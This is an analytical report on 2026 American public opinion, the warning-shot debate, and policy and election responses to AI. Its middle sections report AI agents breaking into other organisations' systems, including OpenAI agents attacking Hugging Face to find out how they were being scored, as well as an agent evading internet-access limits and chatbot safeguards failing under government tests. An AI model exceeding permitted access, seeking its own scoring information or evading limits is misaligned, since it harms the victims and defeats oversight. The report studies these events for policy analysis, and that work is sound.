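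Ranking AI among the top five issues matters little if people vote on their top two. In Jain's poll, taken before the summer's incidents, 6% of voters put AI in their top two. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. Some may doubt that any politician can prevent extinction, and others may not fully mean what they tell a pollster. Either way, they gave officials little reason to fear losing their votes over AI.

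### How much regulation people want

Support for regulation is high, but it depends on how the question is worded. In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. In spring, 75% told YouGov that AI should be more regulated. Politico found much less support for pausing development, with 48% for it and 31% against. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

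Navigator Research found that 66% wanted more regulation in October, six points more than in December 2025. Under the thermostatic model, this rise could mean that people wanted stricter rules than before, or that they thought the government was doing less.

People are less certain about who should regulate. YouGov asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws, and 40% opposed this, 31% supported it and 30% weren't sure. When Navigator let people choose three bodies they trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts, the top choice, and 33% chose a new federal agency. People can want more regulation and still expect Congress to do it badly, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports widespread doubt about whether official policy would work.

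### Countries that worry more, and less

Britons are gloomier than Americans about AI's effect on jobs. YouGov's 2025 surveys asked whether AI had been good or bad for job security. The share answering "good" minus the share answering "bad" was −56 in Britain, −46 in the United States, +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. People in the English-speaking countries were generally more negative than people in western Europe. A British survey by King's College London found that 57% of the public expected AI to cause widespread unemployment, and 22% expected job losses fast enough to cause civil unrest.

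Optimism is most common in parts of Asia. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. International surveys often overstate such contrasts. For example, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 people online in 21 countries for Google, and in countries such as India, people who answer online surveys are usually richer and more urban than the rest of the population. But this sampling problem can't explain the gap between Britain and Spain. The same products are on sale in both countries, so how worried a country's public is must also depend on its economy, its media and what its politicians say.

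### What could have raised the worry

More Americans are using AI, and people who use it are less afraid of it. Navigator found that 26% of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 58% of people who seldom or never used it. Chapman University's yearly survey of fears, described in Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026), found a smaller difference, with 46% of weekly users fearing that AI would harm politics, compared with 55% of people who never used it. Using AI may reassure people, or anxious people may avoid it.

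Young adults took up AI earlier than older adults, yet 65% of Americans under 30 said in the October poll that AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Age and use can have opposite effects on worry, because a young person who uses AI every day may also be looking for a first job. The spread of AI tools therefore explains little of the rise in worry by itself, but it may have made some people more aware of how AI can affect their prospects.

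Fear that AI will take jobs is widespread, but it was already high before AI became a priority. In August 2025, 71% of Americans worried that AI would put too many people out of work permanently, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in Liberal.gr's *Οι Αμερικανοί φοβούνται ότι η AI θα αφανίσει μόνιμα θέσεις εργασίας*. That month 62% told YouGov that AI would destroy more jobs than it created, and eight months later 64% expected it to reduce the total number of jobs. Fear for jobs and fear of extinction do not always rise together. Between March and June 2025, the share of people concerned about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% in YouGov's surveys, while fewer people expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry.

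Data centres give people something local to oppose. In the October poll, 66% opposed building more of them in the United States and 72% opposed one in their own community, including 58% of Republicans. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an AP poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from about half in 2025. Noise and electricity bills could plausibly explain why people put AI on a list of national priorities, but they don't explain well why more people name AI as a cause of extinction.

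Warnings from inside the industry fit the fear of extinction much better. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned because he thought AI might wipe out humanity, and the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. People may believe a company that warns about its own product, since it seems to be speaking against its interest. But 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, so the warnings may have raised concern mainly by generating news.

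The summer's incidents gave those warnings real examples, above all when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company. The Observatory's director suspected that the incidents and faster progress in AI had raised awareness. Hacking topped the list of risks in October, which is consistent with this, although people had reason to expect AI to be used for hacking before the incidents.

Party leaders may be another cause, as they were for climate change. In August 2025, 36% of both Democrats and Republicans told YouGov that the drawbacks of AI outweighed its benefits. In October 2026, 63% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans called AI bad for society. In September, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans considered its risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Between these surveys, President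 Trump promoted AI and called the warnings a "hoax". The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain. But if AI continues to divide the parties, average concern could keep rising while a law that needs votes from both becomes harder to pass.

### What the timing can and cannot show

Some of the rise came too early for the incidents to have caused it. The Observatory's figure rose from 15% to 24% before the end of 2025. *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that in May 71% of Americans already thought AI was moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the comparable figure at 64% in late September. Different pollsters ran the two surveys, so the lower figure doesn't show that worry fell, but it gives no sign of a surge.

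Publication dates can also mislead. News of Chapman's survey appeared in November 2026, with two fears about AI in the top ten for the first time, but the interviews took place in April, before the incidents. It was also the first year the survey asked specifically about AI, so these fears could not have made the list earlier, however common they were.

Navigator's figures show the timing best. The share putting AI in their top five rose by four points in the eight months to August, then by ten points in about two months. Slow changes, such as wider use of AI or gradual job losses, would not cause such a sudden rise by themselves. News of the hacking broke in July, so people had probably heard about it by the August survey, when the rise was still modest. Most of the increase came later, as more details emerged, insiders issued warnings and the midterm campaign got under way. The warnings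 and the campaign therefore look more important than the first reports of the hacking, but their effects cannot be fully separated using these figures, because insiders often cited the hacking in their warnings and candidates used both.

People who follow stories about AI were probably more worried to begin with, so asking people whether they followed the news doesn't show whether it raised their worry. When a story breaks in the middle of a survey, researchers can test its effect better by comparing people who answered the day before with people who answered the day after. Politico's September survey didn't allow this comparison because its interviews began just after Anthropic's chief executive published his call for a slowdown.

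Repeating the same questions at regular intervals also helps track changes in opinion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked more than 1,300 Americans about AI in February and March, and a similar number in June and July. The second round came before the September warnings, so a third would show how far opinion moved after them, and whether it moved more among Democrats, young people or those who never use AI.

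## Did the AI incidents of 2026 work as warning shots?

In several incidents in the summer of 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered organisations' systems without permission. Americans gave AI a higher priority that autumn. People who study AI risk had argued for years about whether such incidents would make governments act. Many hoped for a warning shot, an accident or near miss that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. Others expected governments to ignore one, and some thought governments would act without one.

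*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes warning shots from fire alarms, which are signs that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can reason roughly as broadly as people, is close. An AI's attempt to break out of a laboratory is a warning shot. An AI's gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have been a fire alarm if experts had agreed beforehand that human-level reasoning would soon follow, but they had not.

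### Nobody wants to look frightened

The best-known argument in this debate comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored the smoke. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded. If all three had behaved as they would alone, at least one would have responded in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98).

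Yudkowsky attributed this to pluralistic ignorance. Each student tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw only calm faces. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argued that AI would never have such a signal. When a machine does something impressive, people can always conclude that the task was easier than it looked, as they did after a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, but he flew two years later. Researchers who say that AGI is distant would change their minds once they could see how to build it, which would be very late.

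The weakest step in Yudkowsky's argument is the inference that alarm will never be socially acceptable because every sign will be open to dispute. He himself pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, yet people obey the alarm. A disputed event could therefore make alarm about AI socially acceptable if enough prominent people took the event seriously. This partly happened in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies called for slower development and a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI". But President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax, so there was still no signal that everyone accepted.

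### What COVID-19 does and does not predict

Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* (2022) that warning shots would probably do little to make governments act on AI. In early 2021 he had told people who worried about AI to treat COVID-19 as a practice run. If they could not get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more infectious or deadly, he argued, they would not get governments to coordinate on AI.

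Soares thought the ban should have been much easier to win after such a deadly and expensive pandemic, since governments often paid for the research themselves and few people had a stake in it. Yet by 2022 he judged that campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the argument that it could cause a catastrophe is more abstract.

His argument holds only if COVID-19 was a warning about laboratories, and many people did not see it as one. *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* argues that American laboratories escaped new restrictions because the virus did not come from them. It predicts that the government would nearly shut down AI research if the media could blame millions of deaths on one large AI company. This is also a guess, but responsibility was clearer in the AI case. People never agreed on who was to blame for COVID-19,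 whereas OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed that its own agents had carried out the main attack of 2026.

Other critics objected that Soares was relying on one case, and listed strong government responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug, the threat from asteroids and the loose weapons of the former Soviet Union. A defender replied that AI is harder than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. That may be true, but it makes the claim almost impossible to test on past cases, because every success becomes an example of an easier problem. It also sets such a high standard that a warning shot could lead to a useful law and still count as a failure.

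A strong response can also go in the wrong direction. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* cites Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union launched in 1957, as a shock that changed institutions. The United States sped up because its rival seemed to be ahead. It founded NASA the following year and spent far more on science. An AI incident could likewise speed up AI development if it mainly convinces officials that the technology is powerful.

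### Would leaders act to save themselves?

Some people think governments will act on AI without a disaster, because AI threatens the powerful as well as everyone else. Politicians could wait for an oil spill before regulating tankers because the spill was not going to kill them. If they come to believe that a single AI failure could kill them, they should treat it like a possible war. Governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to abolish them.

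This argument holds only if leaders believe in the danger and then respond by limiting the technology. Nuclear history casts doubt mainly on the second step. When American leaders learned that an atomic bomb was possible, they decided to build one first. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to disarm, and they later built tens of thousands of warheads. They set up a hotline and banned most nuclear tests in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly led to war. This suggests a near miss helped even though the leaders' own lives were already at stake.

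### What happened, and when people learned of it

The main incident began inside OpenAI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that Soham Mehta, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told a congressional panel that it developed during a training run between May and July. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were looking for information about how OpenAI scored their performance. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

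Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until 20 July. OpenAI and METR published detailed reports on 26 August.

On 30 July, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests dating back to April. It reported a fourth case in September. Agents also entered an Australian government portal, and in late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. None of these cases caused reported deaths.

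The responses came from companies, Congress, the White House and foreign governments.

| Week of | Response | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | The heads of OpenAI and Nvidia are due to meet Senator Mark Warner | None |
| 17 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | None (company decision) |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it has halted some tests and paused riskier training | None (company decision) |
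| 7 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | Hearing or inquiry |
| 21 September | The United States and China announce a channel for AI incidents and further talks | Voluntary deal |
| 21 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause for its most capable models | None (company decision) |
| 28 September | Reports that OpenAI has shelved its next model | None (company decision) |
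| 28 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary deal |
| 28 September | A Senate hearing takes place, and an official confirms a federal inquiry into AI companies | Hearing or inquiry |
| 16 November | Trump and Xi agree that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI | Statement |
| 30 November | The White House and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord | Voluntary deal |

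Officials were interested from the start. *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence's top Democrat* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported Warner's planned meeting on 28 July. But most formal responses came in September, after the detailed reports were published. Hawley wrote to OpenAI two weeks later, and *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) quotes him as citing "new, disturbing evidence". The number of agents and the way they had worked together seem to have alarmed him more than the first news of a break-in. If so, a warning shot is more effective when somebody investigates it and publishes the results.

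### The companies slowed down, for a while

One reader of Soares's essay suggested that a warning shot might persuade AI companies to be more careful even if no government acted, which could give safety researchers another couple of years. Another reader was running a prediction market, which stood at 7%, on whether some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028.

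The companies reacted in 2026, sometimes to their own disadvantage. In August, OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. Then, on 3 September, just over seven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, it began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first of its models that it had rated as having a critical level of hacking ability.

Another incident on 20 September, in which an agent got around limits on its internet access during training, led to the wider pause. Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in internal tests. Shelving a release is stronger evidence of concern than a statement, since the company loses sales and its rivals gain time.

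The companies themselves decided how long each of these pauses lasted. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and no outside body had the power to check whether that confidence was justified. The incidents worked as a warning to the companies, but they led to delays of weeks or months rather than the years Soares's reader had hoped for.

### The White House accord

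On 29 September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump issued an executive order the same day. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

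Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could decide to stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The accord therefore belongs on the third rung of the ladder. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving it legal force.

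By early December it had set a timetable instead. Officials met the companies on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of their models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce controls, including some to stop models from entering systems unexpectedly |
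| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee review whether they are keeping to the accord |

The accord's promised controls on models that enter other systems closely match what went wrong in the summer. That match is better evidence than the timing alone that the incidents influenced the accord. The accord also leaves much to the companies, which hire their own auditors, set up their own controls and promise only to try to meet the commitment on board review.

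The thermostatic model implies that the accord could weaken demand for a law. Navigator's poll in early October, soon after the signing, showed no sign of this. Support for more regulation was higher than in December 2025.

### Hearings, inquiries and a lawsuit

Hawley's letter asked OpenAI 16 questions and demanded documents by 1 October, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces senate probe after Rogue AI agents breach Hugging Face* (2026). His subcommittee held its hearing on 30 September. Hawley said that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declined to attend.

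The senators agreed that the incident was serious but disagreed about what to do. Hawley, a Republican, wanted AI developers to pay for the harm their products cause, as other manufacturers do. Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about what models can do and when they misbehave, and several senators supported him. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), the senators were divided over whether slowing AI down would let China take the lead. Krishnan reported that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps. Australia also held a hearing, and both hearings belong on the second rung.

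The federal inquiry is weak evidence that the government reacted to the incidents. An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. But Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, so the incidents did not prompt it, though they may have given the FTC more to investigate.

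The courts could produce a binding limit without any new law. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised access to computers. The group wants a court order to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems, and is not asking for money. Liu reported that OpenAI acknowledged the breach was serious but said the lawsuit had no merit.

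It isn't clear how well existing law fits harm caused by AI agents. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim has to show that a company had a duty to be careful, failed in it and caused a legally recognised injury. Criminal law usually also requires a guilty state of mind, which is hard to establish if nobody intended what an agent did. The congressional panel that Keith covered therefore also discussed compulsory insurance, modelled on the American law on nuclear accidents.

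Congress can also produce warnings by commissioning tests. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, tested whether four leading chatbots would help plan terrorist attacks. Their safeguards held at first, but all four eventually gave potentially dangerous information. Hassan used the results in November to call for legislation, and she planned hearings for the new Congress, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). OpenAI replied that the tests had used an older version of ChatGPT. The tests gave Hassan evidence without anyone being attacked, but companies can always respond to such tests by pointing to a newer model.

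### Talks with China

The American government did begin to treat AI as a security matter, as the nuclear comparison predicts. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue, even though Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. By 26 September they had agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on faster work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the new dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

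Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*). Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Bessent later said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extended a principle that Xi and President Biden had accepted for nuclear weapons in 2024.

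The US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in Chinese state media. The United States was trying to reduce the risk of an accident while keeping its lead over China. American leaders did much the same with nuclear weapons, so the comparison between the two technologies seems sound, but it offers little hope that either country will stop building more powerful AI. The incident channel resembles the hotline of 1963, which helped the United States and the Soviet Union communicate in a crisis but did not limit their arsenals.

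### A poor fit for a focusing event

The AI incidents meet only some of Birkland's conditions for a focusing event. They were rare, and the attack on Hugging Face was over within three days. But the training run behind it had lasted weeks, and Anthropic's cases went back months. The harm was hard to see, and limited because Hugging Face repelled the attack.

The public and officials also learned of the danger after the companies did, and the companies released much of the information in stages. Without those disclosures, people might never have heard of some of the incidents, since an intrusion into a computer system, unlike an oil spill, can go unnoticed. But a company that discloses its own accident can choose when to do so and announce its remedy at the same time. OpenAI disclosed the September incident and its wider pause in the same week.

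Three Mile Island is the closest of the earlier cases because it also caused little visible damage. The AI incidents had a clearer culprit, and several bills and proposals on liability, incident reporting and insurance were ready or nearly ready. But a binding law faced strong opposition because the White House and the industry preferred voluntary promises. After Three Mile Island, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could impose stricter safety rules without waiting for Congress. The United States had no comparable agency for AI in 2026, so the quickest response available to the president was a set of promises.

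The incidents could still lead to a law. The December meeting took place less than five months after the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Congress took about 17 months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez ran aground.

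## What have lawmakers and voters done about AI as concern rose?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union and a few American states had such laws, and voters in many American towns had blocked data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI. Some of these laws predated widespread worry about AI, and the local votes were mostly about issues other than safety.

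### Laws and concern on one timeline

The table shows the main laws alongside three measures of American concern about AI: the share of people who are more concerned than excited about it (Pew), the share who name it as a likely cause of human extinction (Existential Risk Observatory), and the share who put it among their top five issues (Navigator).

| Year | New rules | Moves in the other direction | Concern among Americans |
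|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The European Commission proposes the AI Act | | 37% more concerned than excited |
| 2023 | | | 52% more concerned than excited |
| 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | California's governor vetoes SB 1047 | 15% name AI |
| 2025 | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | President Trump orders a legal campaign against state AI laws | 50% more concerned than excited, 24% name AI |
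| 2026 | Connecticut's SB 5, Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 813 | The EU delays its high-risk duties, and the White House opposes Utah's HB 286 | 34% name AI in summer, 21% put it in their top five in October |

The European Commission proposed the AI Act about 19 months before ChatGPT's release, so widespread public concern can hardly have prompted it. Officials and specialists designed it to ban a few uses of AI and to impose duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applicants. Public attention later affected what the law covers. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament pushed for duties on general-purpose models, and the final text requires the makers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce serious risks.

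In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems from that August to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The reasons had little to do with public opinion of AI. Companies had complained that the technical standards they needed were not ready, and the Commission wanted to reduce costs for business.

California offers a better comparison, because the same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on frontier AI and the same governor, Gavin Newsom, decided on both. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to test them for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down, and would have let the state sue over serious harm. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees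 who raise concerns. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

Broad concern about AI barely changed in that year. Awareness of the extinction risk did rise, which may have helped SB 53 pass, but the bill had changed much more than public opinion had. SB 53 is a disclosure rule, a step weaker than the binding limits in SB 1047, and at least one large developer, Anthropic, supported it. This does not fit well with Otto Barten's view that low awareness was a major reason bills like SB 1047 failed.

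Other states' laws also depended on a few persistent people. Alex Bores, a member of New York's Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Manny Rutinel helped write Colorado's 2024 law on AI. Americans in every state saw the same news about AI, but only a few states passed laws on frontier models. Bills on AI in general were much more common. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Many dealt with narrower subjects, such as faked images.

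AI jumped up the public's list of priorities in the autumn of 2026, too late to explain most of this. Wiener's and Bores's bills were already law, and California legislators had been working on SB 813 since early 2025. The rise in concern in 2023 is a more plausible cause, since hardly any state legislator had proposed rules for frontier models before then. Public concern probably gave legislators a reason to take up the subject, and each bill's contents and the strength of its opponents then decided whether it passed.

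### Who may regulate AI?

While states were passing these laws, parts of the federal government were trying to override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

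The White House also intervened in Utah, where Republicans control the legislature. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, had proposed HB 286, a bill much like California's SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, a White House office wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on the bill did not prevent him from winning a Republican primary, though the result doesn't show that voters cared about the bill.

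*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate between Fiefia and Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA. Schruers argued that companies need rules they can follow in all 50 states, and that inconsistent requirements hurt small companies most. For example, some state laws require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that depends on his assumptions about how fast companies will adopt AI.

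Fiefia accepted that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he objected to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". A June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, contained such a freeze (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Later that month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing this kind of freeze.

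Much of this disagreement depends on what Congress would put in place of the state laws. A federal "ceiling" stops states from going further, so a weak one would leave some people with less protection than they have now. A federal "floor" sets a minimum and lets stricter state laws stand, so companies would still face different rules in different states. On 19 November, after the election, Trahan published an outline that changed their bill from a ceiling to a floor.

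### How 56% and 1% can both be right

On 3 November 2026, Americans elected the whole House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate and most state governors. In the survey of voters that CNN published, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. A week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI had come last in his own survey of what drove people's votes, at 1%. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, called this an apparent disconnect.

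Cygnal is a partisan pollster, but other polls have found similar results. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which less than 1% of respondents named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. It also cites a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth out of eleven issues, ahead of only climate change.

These figures differ mainly because CNN's question let people rate every issue highly, while the others made them choose. Suppose 100 voters consider eleven issues, and each calls six of them major and picks one as the most important. The average issue is then major for about 55 voters but the top issue for only nine, so most voters can call an issue major even if almost none of them rank it first. In CBS News (2026)'s exit poll, the economy came first when voters had to pick one issue. About nine in ten voters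 in that poll treated corruption and the cost of living as major concerns, so 56% is low by comparison.

The wording also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about an electricity bill could count as an AI voter. And some people may have been giving a general opinion about AI rather than explaining their vote. Cato reports that the share who called AI and data centres crucial or major was 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas and 53% in Mississippi. Ohio had 21 local measures on data centres that day, while Texas and Mississippi had none. If the answers reflected how much the issue had come up in people's own elections, Ohio's share should have been clearly higher than the other two.

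Several news organisations published similar figures, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that the firm SSRS ran one poll of tens of thousands of voters for several outlets, so NBC's and CNN's figures probably come from the same interviews. The margin of error for the full sample is 0.6 points, so sampling error is not a serious worry, but the results all depend on one set of questions and one method.

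An issue can change a vote without being the voter's first priority. If a voter in Wlezien's model gives AI a weight of 0.05 out of 1 and the candidates are 40 points apart on it, AI adds 2 points (0.05 × 40) to the candidate she agrees with. That decides her vote only if the candidates are within 2 points of each other on everything else. In a polarised country, most voters see a much larger gap between the candidates. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their own community and still voted Republican.

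Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on after winning. People chose AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies. Regulating AI would therefore please many voters, but most probably wouldn't vote against a politician for ignoring it.

### Why AI can't take credit for the result

The Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Two days after the election, they had gained a net 262 seats in state legislatures. Many of the winners had attacked the AI industry. Several news reports concluded that AI as an issue had hurt the industry's allies, and they may be right, but it is very hard to tell.

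Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). At the time of publication, 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were boosters. This would be evidence that supporting AI hurt them if boosters were much rarer among the Republicans who kept equally competitive seats, but the article does not make that comparison. Republicans scored an average of 3.64 on data centres, against 1.97 for Democrats, so most Republicans who lost their seats would be boosters even if data centres had not affected anyone's vote.

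The swing had many other causes. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump. Most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy, that his immigration enforcement had gone too far and that military action against Iran was wrong. Those who thought the economy was bad voted for Democrats.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo, makes a more careful case for an effect on the vote. Their August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults found that 65% opposed data centres in their communities, including 52% of Republicans. Of those opponents, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still associated with planning to vote Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

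But people who had decided to vote against Trump's party may have turned against data centres because he was promoting them. One survey can't show which came first. It would help to compare the swing in places where a company had proposed a data centre with the swing in similar places without one, as Stokes did for wind turbines in Ontario.

Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached, according to a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills. But Abbott lost his race, while Shapiro won his.

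The most suggestive race was in South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet the Republican senator Darline Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Andrews's advertisements said that Graham cared more about the president's projects than about living costs, so even here the criticism over data centres was part of an argument about prices and loyalty to Trump.

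Lawmakers may still conclude that candidates lost because of AI, even if they didn't. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told a reporter that members of Congress would now fear opposing voters on AI more than they feared the industry's spending. A mistaken belief about why candidates lost can change policy as much as a correct one. Ontario's government, for example, stopped approving wind turbines even though they had cost it few votes.

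### What the AI money bought

Two political networks funded by the AI industry and its investors fought each other during the campaign. NDTV Profit gives these totals:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation that replaces state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI | Anthropic and supporters of AI safety |
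| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The winning percentages, 85% and 59%, are weak evidence of which network was more effective, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats who would have won without it. The spending totals are also uncertain. Together they come to $117 million, but an independent tracker cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) found only $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The networks may have included state races and other costs in their totals.

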